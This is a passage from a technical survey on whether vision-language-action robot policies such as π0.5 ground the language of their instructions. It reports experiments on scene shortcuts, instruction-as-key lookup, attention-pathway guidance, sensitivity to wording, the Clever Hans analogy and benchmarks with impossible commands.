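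The noun test is weaker than it looks for the Object suite. According to the paper's appendix, the procedure searched each instruction for names from a fixed list of 45. The list includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce", but not "soup", "milk", "ketchup", "juice" or "dressing". In five of the ten Object tasks, it would therefore have changed "basket" but not the target's name, so a policy that read the target's name perfectly could have passed.

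A drop in success at the original task after a random sentence is ambiguous too, because an obedient robot would not fetch the soup on hearing about an umbrella. A comparison with requests for another object resolves the ambiguity. If a policy acted on the content of its instruction, a clear request for the milk should stop it from fetching the ketchup more reliably than nonsense would. In the Object suite, nonsense stopped the original task more reliably than requests for another object did.

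| Policy | Completed the original task after a random sentence | Completed the original task after a request for another object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.9% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 52.8% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 49.2% | 84.4% |

Both claims can therefore be partly right, because a sentence can affect a policy's movements without determining their goal. Every instruction in the Object suite has the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket". A request for the milk has this form too, so the policy carries out the familiar movement. A sentence about an umbrella is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, and its unfamiliarity makes the movement unreliable, much as a blurred camera picture might, even though the policy doesn't use the sentence's content.

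Grant and colleagues' test of negation fits this explanation. When they put "do not" in front of the usual instruction, π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction. The policies still register the name of the requested object, since Jiang and colleagues could read it from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T with simple probes. It is fair to say that these policies ignore the instruction when choosing between objects in a scene where they learned one task, but not that they ignore it altogether, because in the Goal suite the instruction clearly selects the task.

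### Would broader training prevent it?

All of these policies were fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, often just a few dozen. One reasonable objection is that the experiments show the effects of such fine-tuning, and that a policy trained on thousands of tasks would behave differently. Ignoring the instruction hurts a policy's performance more when its training data contain many tasks per scene, and Ai and colleagues' π0.7, which was trained much more broadly, does follow varied instructions in unfamiliar homes.

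However, broad training beforehand does not protect a policy from later fine-tuning. π0.5 and GR00T were both broadly trained, and both went for the wrong object. Fang and colleagues found the same problem on a real arm, using a version of π0.5 already trained on DROID, a large and varied set of real-robot recordings. For most scenes, they fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration each of two others, then ran ten trials per instruction. In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and the 20 demonstrations showed the arm taking the middle one. When asked for the left cup, the arm touched it in only 20 per cent of trials; when asked for the right cup, it did so in only 30 per cent.

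The policy retained some of its earlier training. In another scene, where fine-tuning had included only a cup, it succeeded in five of ten trials when asked for a cube and in six of ten when asked for a basketball. In four of its five failures with the cube, it reverted to the behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

More varied fine-tuning data might prevent this, but the available test does not isolate the effect. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene, and fine-tuned five policies on them. They tested the policies at five cumulative levels of difficulty, starting with small shifts in the objects' positions and then adding larger shifts, rearranged scenes, unfamiliar objects and finally reworded instructions. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 65.2 per cent of trials at the first level, 24.1 per cent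 at the fourth and 18.0 per cent at the fifth, so most of the decline came before the wording changed. The low scores may also partly reflect a lack of practice, since there were only about four demonstrations per task. The experiment shows that training on several tasks per scene does not make a policy robust in general, but it does not show whether such training makes a policy obey a conflicting command.

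Fang and colleagues' results suggest that a few demonstrations of the competing tasks can make a large difference. In a scene where the usual task was to stack a cup, a policy fine-tuned with one demonstration of each alternative succeeded in two of ten trials when asked to put the cup on a plate and in two of ten when asked to put it in a basket. With two demonstrations of each, it succeeded in eight of ten trials on each task. Adding the second demonstration helped less with the row of cups, where success rose from one to four trials in ten for the left cup and fell from three to two for the right.

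## The instruction as a key to a memorised movement

A policy can respond to every change of command and still lack grounding. When the command names the sauce, the policy may move the arm to where the sauce stood in training, whether or not the bottle is there now. The word "sauce" then works like a key that retrieves a stored movement. Asking for a different object does not always expose this instruction shortcut.

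Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, contrast two idealised policies. Both receive an image v and an instruction ℓ.

- A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), and locates it in the current image: p(a | g(v, r(ℓ))).
- A lookup policy finds the training instruction most similar to the new one, k(ℓ), and reproduces the movement that went with it: p(a | k(ℓ)).

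The lookup formula does not include the image. Real policies are less rigid, because camera images still correct the movement once the arm is near an object.

### Why a new request can miss the shortcut

Suppose that, at the table from the earlier example, the soup is on the right and the sauce is on the left. The robot learned to fetch the soup at this table and the sauce in other layouts, where the sauce was also on the left. Three kinds of policy would behave as follows.

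| Test | Grounded policy | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the sauce and leave everything in place | Left, takes the sauce | Right, takes the soup | Left, takes the sauce |
| Swap the soup and the sauce, then ask for the soup | Left, takes the soup | Right, takes the sauce | Right, takes the sauce |
| Move the sauce to the back, put milk on the left, then ask for the sauce | Back, takes the sauce | Right, takes the soup | Left, takes the milk |

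A policy with an instruction shortcut passes when the tester changes only the request, because the requested object is still in its usual place. Swapping the two objects exposes the fault but doesn't show which shortcut caused it. To tell the shortcuts apart, the tester has to change the request and also move the requested object away from its usual place.

A policy can learn this shortcut even when scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, is high. The shortcut depends on how uncertain the object's position is once the instruction is known. If a request for the sauce always comes with a bottle on the left, a policy can fit the demonstrations without locating the bottle, even if the same table is used for many other tasks. Chen and colleagues derive the same result for flow matching, the training method behind π0.5 and GR00T. When the instruction nearly determines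 the recorded movement, a policy can reach a low loss by choosing the movement from the instruction alone.

### Familiar movements in the wrong situation

Chen and colleagues changed the scene or the request in 381 trials with π0.5 to see what a policy does when it fails, and a person labelled what the arm did. The arm carried out the original task in 200 trials, carried out a different task from its training in 59, and joined pieces of several tasks in five. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 101 trials, and its movement was incoherent in only 16. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and mostly agreed on which showed a familiar movement (Cohen's κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers chose these changes to provoke failures, so the proportions do not measure how often a robot would fail in ordinary use.

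The 59 switches to another trained task are the best evidence that the policy uses the instruction to look up a memorised movement. In one group of trials in LIBERO's Goal suite, the researchers changed several parts of the request at once, and π0.5 carried out another trained task in 21 of 30 trials. Changing the request should not affect a policy that ignores it. But π0.5 also appears to use a scene shortcut in the Spatial suite, where the researchers named a new destination for the bowl and the arm put it in the original place in all 30 trials.

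The arm still used vision to adjust its movement. In nine trials in the Object suite, Chen and colleagues kept the original instruction, put a different object where the requested one usually stood, and then shifted that object by 10 centimetres. The arm followed the shift every time and picked up the wrong object, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates.

Chen and colleagues also found a fault in the code released with LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. In tests with a changed task, the code gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new one. A policy that fetched the original object was following its instruction, so failures recorded in these tests with the uncorrected code are not evidence against the policy. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem. With the correct instructions, π0.5 still succeeded in only 11.0 per cent of trials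 on changed tasks in the Object suite. A scripted program given the objects' positions succeeded in 90 of 100, so most of the tasks were feasible.

### Six policies and three destinations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran both tests with moved objects on six VLAs. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was going even if the robot then dropped the object. They call it a reach if the gripper first closed on the requested object.

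In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another object in five tasks from the Object suite, while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six policies closed the gripper where the requested object had been in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old location in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42.

They then kept five scenes unchanged and asked for a different object in each. They paired scenes and objects so that the requested object's current location, its location in training and the location of the scene's usual task were all different. The table shows in how many trials the gripper first closed at each location.

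| Policy | Trials | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

TurboVLA is a small, fast model, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates actions one token at a time. Both failed almost completely, as did the other four policies. The arm reached the requested object in two of 1,000 trials. But the causes differed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, while the three π models mostly went where the requested object had been in training.

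Policies fail more often when an object is moved farther. In LIBERO's Goal suite, Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to new positions and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached every object less than 20 centimetres from its old place, 55 per cent of those 20 to 30 centimetres away, and 24 per cent of those farther away. π0 reached 42.5 per cent of those less than 20 centimetres away and none beyond that. A test that moves objects only slightly could therefore miss the shortcut, because the policy can correct for a small shift by sight.

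### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object and π0 did not, which raises the question of whether π0.5 could still find the object in the picture. Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the words naming an object paid to each part of the main camera's picture. In π0.5, the moved object received 6.4 times as much attention as an average part of the picture, while in π0 it received slightly less than average. The same difference was present before either model was fine-tuned on LIBERO. π0.5 thus appeared to locate the object, yet usually sent the arm elsewhere.

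Information from the instruction can reach the action tokens, from which the model generates the movement, by two routes. On the grounding pathway, the object's name first passes into the parts of the model that represent the picture, and the action tokens then attend to those parts. On the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by masking the attention between the relevant parts in every layer, without changing the picture or the instruction.

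They repeated the test with swapped objects. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object where the robot had learned to pick up something else, so a memorised movement could have reached it by luck. The count of reaches below excludes those cases, but the count of completed tasks includes them.

| Blocked route in π0.5 | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
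|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated all reaches, so π0.5 must already have been using some visual grounding. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the number of reaches, so the words were also directing the arm away from the object they named through that pathway. A repeat with 250 trials gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches when neither pathway was blocked, none when the grounding pathway was blocked, and 71 when the direct pathway was blocked.

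In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked. In the repeat, it reached the object in 213 of 250 trials with the grounding pathway blocked. Either pathway was usually enough on its own because both led to the same place, so ordinary training and testing don't reveal the conflict.

In another experiment, the researchers let the action tokens read an instruction for a different object while the picture was still combined with the correct instruction. When the correct instruction asked for orange juice, the arm went to the other object's old place in 16 of 50 trials. It never went there when the action tokens read the correct instruction or none. In a second task, the other instruction did not have this effect, but removing the correct one from the direct pathway raised reaches for the soup from 21 to 41 out of 50.

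The two routes are not perfectly separate because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the instruction tokens in π0.5 already contain some information from the picture. The arm also still went to the old place in 86 trials when both routes were blocked and no information about the instruction could reach it, which suggests that the pictures alone caused some of the reaches. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches, which fits the finding that its attention did not follow the moved object.

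### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues used the diagnosis to develop a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which requires no further training. π0.5 turns random numbers into a movement in ten steps, and at each step it predicts a velocity v, the direction and size of the shift.

1. Compute v as usual.
2. Compute it again while preventing the main camera's picture from taking in the object names. The difference from v is the grounding effect, v_g.
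3. Compute it once more while preventing the action tokens from reading the instruction. The difference from v is the direct effect, v_d.
4. Replace v with

   v + a × v_g − b × v_d

The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1, which amplifies the grounding effect and removes the direct effect. They leave the gripper's opening and closing unchanged.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Positive velocities point towards the moved object, and negative ones point towards its old place. Suppose v is −0.2. Without the grounding pathway, v would be −0.3, so v_g is +0.1. Without the direct pathway, v would be +0.1, so v_d is −0.3. The corrected velocity is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.6, so the arm turns towards the object.

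Fang and colleagues' guidance method amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. In this example, the two effects add up to −0.2, so amplifying them together would push the arm further towards the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar result when they tested the method on the moved soup. The arm reached the soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21, and mostly went to the butter now in the soup's old place.

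| Test of π0.5 | Reached the target | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Object suite, objects moved | 22.0% → 52.6% | 16.6% → 40.8% |
| Goal suite, objects moved | 75.8% → 87.0% | 33.2% → 40.8% |
| Spatial suite, objects moved | 90.0% → 90.0% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| New requests in unchanged scenes, average of the three suites | 44.6% → 50.4% | 29.6% → 34.3% |
| Original LIBERO tasks | Not reported | 96.7% → 95.2% |

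Results in the Object suite varied widely between objects. With guidance, π0.5 reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none. It still never reached the ketchup, the salad dressing or the barbecue sauce. The barbecue sauce's name drew no more attention to the right bottle than other objects' names did, so there was little grounding to amplify. Guidance also barely helped π0, which reached the target in 1.2 per cent of trials with it.

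Zhang and colleagues chose a and b using some of the starting positions they later used for evaluation. In trials with tasks and starting positions that were not used to choose a and b, success in the Object suite still rose from 13.9 to 28.2 per cent. The extra calculations make each query about 50 per cent slower, and all the tests were in simulation.

Since the guidance does not change the model's parameters, the robot must already have had the skill to complete the additional tasks.

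### Which shortcut does π0.5 take?

Zhang and colleagues' results conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues. When Jiang and colleagues asked for another object in the same suite, π0.5 went for the original one in 86.5 per cent of trials. In Zhang and colleagues' test, π0.5 went to the original object's place in 18 per cent of trials and to the requested object's old place in 78.5 per cent.

The choice of requests explains part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues asked for every other movable object in all ten scenes, which gives 50 combinations, while Zhang and colleagues used five selected ones. The suite has only two training places, with five of the ten objects assigned to each, so another object chosen at random has a 4 in 9 chance of sharing the original object's training place. If the two share a place, a policy with an instruction shortcut would go to the original object, and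 Jiang and colleagues' measure would count this as keeping to the original task.

However, that is not enough to explain the 86.5 per cent. If π0.5 always went to the original object when the two places coincided, and did so 18 per cent of the time when they did not, the total would be about 54 per cent.

The measures also differ, since Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed and Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the arm made a committed move towards. If the arm went to the sauce's old place, where milk now stood, Jiang and colleagues would have counted the trial under neither the requested object nor the original one. But their figures for those two objects add up to 99.5 per cent, so there can have been almost no such trials.

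The training of the two policies may matter more. Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released version of π0.5, fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites, including Goal, where a policy needs the instruction to identify the task. Jiang and colleagues say that the π0.5 whose internals they examined was fine-tuned on the Object suite. If they used that version for the behavioural test too, and trained it on no other suite, it never needed the instruction for this purpose during training.

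Two of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA that always followed the scene had been fine-tuned on the Object suite alone. SmolVLA fits less well, because it mostly followed the scene even though its checkpoint was not specific to that suite. Neither paper tests the explanation. Running both versions of π0.5 on all 50 combinations, with both measures, would probably settle the conflict between the two papers' results. In both studies, π0.5 rarely went to the requested object.

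### When one word changes the result

If an instruction works as a key, a small change in wording might retrieve the wrong movement or none at all. On average, π0.5 performs well with paraphrases. Chen and colleagues found success rates between 90.8 and 99.0 per cent in the four suites with LIBERO-PRO's reworded instructions. But particular words could still make the policy fail without lowering the average much.

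Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, searched for such words. They had a language model propose pairs of phrases that differed by one edit, then ran each phrase 50 times with π0.5 or 72 times with π0. π0.5 turned on a stove in 100 per cent of trials when they wrote "switch on the stove" and in 2 per cent when they wrote "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success by 56 percentage points.

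π0 was also sensitive, even though Watts and Cui used a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on several phrasings of each task. In one task it succeeded 69 per cent of the time when the instruction mentioned a "purple eggplant" and 8 per cent when it left out the colour. In another task, adding "purple" made it do worse by 30 points. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, although the two spellings mean the same thing.

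These are among the largest differences found in a deliberate search, so they do not show how much a typical rewording matters. Watts and Cui also did not correct for testing many pairs. They expected about 21 of the 426 candidate pairs for π0.5 to pass their threshold for statistical significance by chance. Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 100 to 2 per cent, but it may explain some of the smaller differences.

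The sensitivity was concentrated in tasks that π0.5 had been fine-tuned on. On those tasks, 44 per cent of the candidate pairs produced a significant difference of at least 18 points. On other LIBERO tasks, only 5 per cent did, about what chance alone would produce. Deliberately convoluted instructions had a similar effect, lowering success from 97 to 47 per cent on the fine-tuned tasks but only from 52 to 48 per cent on the others, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

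This pattern fits the idea of a key, since a policy can only have memorised keys for tasks it was trained on. "Hot plate" might resemble a training instruction about a plate more than the one about the stove. In a second pair of phrases, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6 per cent of the time with "turn on the stove". That is surprising because "turn on the stove" is an instruction in the Goal suite, where the policy nearly always carries it out. If this pair came from a different scene, the familiar phrase may have triggered the movement that belonged to the Goal scene. Watts and Cui measured success but not where the arm went, so both explanations are guesses.

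Some failures that look like missing skills may be due to the wording of the instruction. π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that named objects absent from its training instructions. When Watts and Cui searched for the most effective phrase for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. They then had a language model write general rules for rewording instructions, such as replacing "hot plate" with "stove". Applying the rules before each trial raised π0.5's success on fine-tuned tasks from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent but made no difference on other tasks.

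*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) extends the question to world-action models, using instructions that describe the same spatial goal but name either the object or the reference point first. It also examines whether the video such a model predicts could warn of a coming mistake. Labels describing the videos gave no measurable benefit, but they came from two vision-language models and were too unreliable to support a conclusion.

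### When training makes the instruction necessary

LIBERO's scenes usually reveal the task. RoboFollow, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, uses up to 16 training tasks per scene to test whether policies learn what the words in an instruction mean when the scene does not reveal the task.

The tasks fall into four groups. One involves spatial relations such as "to the left of", and another involves colour, size, shape and the action to perform. In a third, the robot has to pass through given points or leave an object in a given orientation. In the last, it has to follow simple logic such as "not A" and "if A then do B, else do C". Guo and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on 3,750 demonstrations, 50 per task, and tested it at four levels.

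- L0 uses the scenes and instructions from training.
- L1 keeps the instructions but swaps the objects' positions.
- L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar parts of instructions in new ways. A policy that had learned to push a red block and pick up a blue one might have to push the blue one.
- L3 changes both the layout and the instruction.

The objects are simple, and the test tasks require only actions that the robot had practised. The researchers divided each task into stages and gave two scores, to separate choosing the wrong thing from handling it badly. The intent score measures whether the robot attempted the right thing at each stage, such as moving towards the correct object or taking the correct branch of an "if" instruction. The execution score measures whether it physically completed that stage. One fifth of the score depends on the robot stopping once it has finished, so it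 cannot get full marks if it goes on to another task.

The figures below are averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Level | π0.5 intent | π0.5 execution | π0 intent | π0 execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: as in training | 92.1% | 90.4% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| L1: objects swapped | 56.0% | 52.8% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| L2: new instructions | 38.5% | 35.7% | 26.7% | 22.6% |
| L3: both changed | 36.1% | 33.4% | 29.8% | 23.8% |

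Both policies clearly used the instruction at L0, where π0.5's intent score was only 14.9 per cent with an empty instruction. But a policy could also score highly at L0 by treating each training instruction as an arbitrary label, and the sharp drop at the other levels suggests that the policies partly did this. Poor handling explains little of the decline, because the execution scores are only slightly below the intent scores.

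When Guo and colleagues tested spatial relations by swapping the objects but keeping the instructions, π0's intent score fell from 98.2 per cent to zero, while π0.5's fell from 99.1 to 45.5 per cent. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests with moved objects, π0.5 retained some ability to find an object in a new place and π0 had almost none.

However, describing π0.5 as a pure lookup would be too simple. At L2 its intent score was 38.5 per cent with the instruction and 14.3 per cent without it, so the new combinations had some of the intended effect. Part of that difference may be partial credit, since a robot can get one stage right while following a memorised movement. In the tasks with intermediate points and orientations, π0.5 had an intent score of 30.0 per cent at L2 but did not complete any of them.

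More training of the same kind did not close the gap. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 separately on the 16 tasks about colour, size, shape and action. When they increased the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task, the intent score at L2 rose from 33.5 to 37.8 per cent, but the score at L0 rose by about as much. Giving each task five phrasings instead of one raised the score at L3 from 41.5 to 53.0 per cent but barely changed it at L2 (31.6 against 32.0 per cent). A policy trained on varied wording may learn that several phrases belong to one task without learning to recombine their parts. Stronger backbones and other proposed remedies did not close the gap either.

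A small trial on a real robot gave a similar result. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects, although the new tasks may also have been harder. Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied layouts in training would help. Such layouts would make an object's position harder to predict from its name, which extra demonstrations or phrasings cannot do.

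## What would show that a robot grounds a command

A successful trial does not show whether a robot has used its instruction. The same problem arose with Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic problems by tapping a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could count, read and calculate, and in September 1904 a commission found no sign of trickery. But a correct answer did not show whether Hans had used the question. To find out what the horse was responding to, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst separated the question from the cues that usually came with it, in experiments he describes in *Clever Hans*.

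### Clever Hans

Pfungst first showed Hans number cards that no person could see, so that nobody present knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of these 49 tests, compared with 98 per cent of 42 tests where the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that tiredness could not explain the difference. He and von Osten also each whispered a number in the horse's ear and asked for the sum. Hans answered 3 of 31 correctly when neither man knew the other's number, and 29 of 31 when they knew the sum.

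Hans evidently needed to see the questioner. Wearing large blinders, he gave 2 correct answers out of 35 when he could not see the questioner and 50 out of 56 when he could, so the blinders themselves had not upset him. In many earlier tests with smaller blinders, it was unclear whether he could see past the edge, and he answered correctly in 72 per cent of those tests. Anyone who counted them as tests in which he could not see the questioner would have concluded that he did not need to.

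The horse Hans was responding to people's movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and he stopped. To confirm this, Pfungst gave cues that conflicted with the question. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without having asked a question.

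Robotics researchers use versions of Pfungst's experiments with the horse Clever Hans. An empty instruction takes away the command and leaves only the visual cue. When the robot has been trained on many tasks in the same scene, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, the scene alone doesn't show which one to do. A counterfactual instruction asks for one task in a scene that suggests another, as Pfungst set the question against the cue with the fourteen taps.

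Whether a robot appears to ground commands can depend on the scenes used to test it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test of one OpenVLA-OFT policy, trained on all four LIBERO suites, that was given unreadable instructions. The policy succeeded in 10 per cent of trials on Goal, 82 to 86 per cent on Spatial and 100 per cent on Object. It had to learn to use instructions on Goal, yet it needed none on Object. A policy can therefore follow the scene even when some of its training scenes do not reveal the task.

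### Words, objects and stored movements

Philosophers and cognitive scientists asked how words connect to things long before VLAs existed. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them means.

Harnad's proposed solution starts with perception. A system first learns to identify things, so that it gives all horses the same name and doesn't give that name to donkeys. To do this, it has to pick out the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. The names of such categories become elementary symbols, which the system can combine to describe new categories in the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Names that the system can't yet recombine are, in Harnad's words, merely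 "an inert taxonomy".

A robot with a camera and an arm can respond to words with actions instead of more words, but touching a can when it hears "soup" does not show that it connects the word to the can. Training may have connected the word only to a movement towards the right-hand side of the table. Harnad similarly objects that saying symbols must connect to the world "in the right way" is not enough, because finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. He also wants the symbols to have meaning for the system itself, apart from the people who interpret them, which tests of a robot's behaviour cannot establish.

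Ned Block raises a different difficulty in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Behaviour might look intelligent in every test and still come from a list. He imagines programmers listing every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When somebody types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly, but Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

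Block extends the argument to a robot. If its senses register only a finite number of distinct inputs, only a finite number of input sequences can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to each in a table. For an instruction-following robot, the table would hold a movement for every combination of sentence and scene.

Such a table would be finite but impossibly large. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, contains 1,572,864 bits, so the number of possible pictures has more than 470,000 digits. Even in a simplified scene, six objects can occupy 20 marked positions, at most one per position, in 27.9 million ways. With one request per object, the table would need 167 million movements. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations per task, so a real policy could have memorised only a tiny part of the table, and a tester can look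 for requests and layouts outside that part.

### A working definition and five marks

Let G(ℓ, s) be the set of outcomes that satisfy instruction ℓ in scene s. For "put the soup in the basket", G contains the outcomes in which the soup, wherever it starts, ends up in the basket. A robot grounds a command to the extent that G determines what it tries to do. The scene also affects how the arm reaches the goal, but it should not replace the goal the command specifies.

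Five testable marks follow from this definition.

1. When the meaning of the command changes, the robot's goal changes to match.
2. When only the wording changes, the goal stays the same.
3. When the named object moves, the robot goes to its new place.
4. When familiar words appear in a new combination, the robot carries out that combination.
5. When nothing could satisfy the command, so that G is empty, the robot refuses or asks what the person wants.

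The first mark requires the behaviour to change in the right way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that altered instructions influenced the predicted actions, but it compared every prediction with the original demonstration. It therefore leaves open whether the policy used the altered instruction appropriately, a limitation noted in the paper.

A policy can respond strongly to a word and still misuse it. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot had to choose between two objects, either by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue). In rearranged scenes, GR00T N1.6 chose correctly 100 per cent of the time when the instruction gave a position and 5 per cent when it gave a colour. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the colour word must have pushed the policy toward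 the wrong object. The paper attributes this to the policy having linked "red" directly to a movement, such as moving down, without checking where the red object was.

Testing for the second mark requires several phrasings of each command, because a policy may follow one familiar synonym and fail on another, as π0.5 did with "switch on the hot plate". *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme change of wording by translating LIBERO's instructions into ten languages, and success rates fell by 30 to 50 per cent. This result is hard to interpret as a test of grounding, because a person who understood only English would fail too. A fair paraphrase uses words that the policy's backbone has already learned.

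The third mark requires a large enough move, because a policy such as π0.5 can correct for a small shift by sight.

In 2011 the psychologists John Pilley and Alliston Reid reported tests of the fourth mark that also involved an animal, a border collie named Chaser that had learned the names of 1,022 objects. They combined three commands ("take", "paw" and "nose") with the names of three toys in random pairs, and Chaser performed the requested action on the requested toy. They concluded that she understood the command and the name as separate words. However, three commands and three names make only nine pairs, and a dog that had practised all nine could have memorised them, so the strongest evidence comes from pairs that the learner has never practised.

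Robot policies do poorly on new combinations of familiar instructions. Guo and colleagues tested nine policies on tasks with intermediate points and final orientations. Five completed more than 80 per cent of the instructions they were trained on, but none completed more than 2 per cent when the researchers recombined parts of those instructions in the same layout.

### Commands that nothing could satisfy

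The fifth mark has its own benchmarks. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICBench, which changes a few words in 30 LIBERO instructions so that they contradict the scene, while the scene stays the same. An altered instruction might ask for a white bowl when the only bowls are black, name a black plate when there is none, or do both. It might also ask for something spatially impossible, such as putting a wine bottle under a cabinet that has no space beneath it.

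The researchers ran 50 trials per instruction and counted how often the robot completed the original task. These are the success rates for the Goal suite.

| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| False description of the object | 90.2% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| False description of the destination | 84.4% | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| Both descriptions false | 88.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
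| Impossible spatial relation | 76.4% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

In the Spatial and Object suites, the policies completed the original task in 88.2 to 99.8 per cent of trials with contradictory instructions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness", but the term does not fit the Goal suite, where the policies need the words to choose among the ten tasks. A contradictory instruction keeps most of the original words, which are apparently enough for the policies to select the familiar task despite the false word.

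Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measure grounding by subtracting a robot's success rate with contradictory instructions from its success rate with the original ones. A robot that recognised every contradiction would get the highest possible score, but so would one that lost control of its arm whenever it met an unfamiliar phrase. When they tested a corrected policy on a real arm, they interpreted hovering and empty grasps as signs that the policy had detected the contradiction, but confusion could produce the same movements.

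Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) designed *ConflictVLA-Bench* to distinguish refusal from failure. They wrote 1,413 impossible instructions for LIBERO scenes and paired each trial with one in which the same policy received the valid instruction from the same starting position. The eight VLAs they tested completed the original task at the following average rates:

| What made the instruction impossible | Original task completed |
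|---|---|
| It contradicted itself | 69.9% |
| It named an object that was not there | 64.3% |
| It assumed a false spatial relation | 51.0% |
| It asked for something physically impossible | 46.6% |

π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8 per cent of trials with self-contradictory instructions, compared with 95.0 per cent with the valid ones.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which the policy had succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the impossible one. A robot that refused the impossible instruction should have stayed away from the object or stopped moving. On average, the gripper still came 59 to 74 per cent as far towards the original object as it had in the valid trial, depending on the policy. The arm's movements shrank by only 13 to 37 per cent. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence, in which the robot pursues the original task but fails at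 it. Individual trials varied widely, and the researchers do not claim that every failure was of this kind.

They also compared the gripper's path over the first 20 actions with its path in the valid trial. The average similarity was at least 0.65 for every policy, and a score of 0.65 corresponds to a gap of about 4 centimetres. This is weaker evidence, because both paths start at the same point and even a motionless arm would score fairly high over so few actions.

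Telling the policies to check whether the task was possible did not reliably help. π0-FAST then completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often after impossible instructions, but its success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The longer prompt seems to have disrupted both policies in general without making them more selective.

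Most VLAs output only movements, so they cannot say that a request is impossible. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLA to detect commands that refer to missing objects or conditions, reply with a question or correction, and act on a plausible alternative. The training data paired valid commands with ones based on a false premise. The paper reports that detection of false premises improved by 97.56 per cent over the baselines, and successful responses to them by 50.78 per cent.

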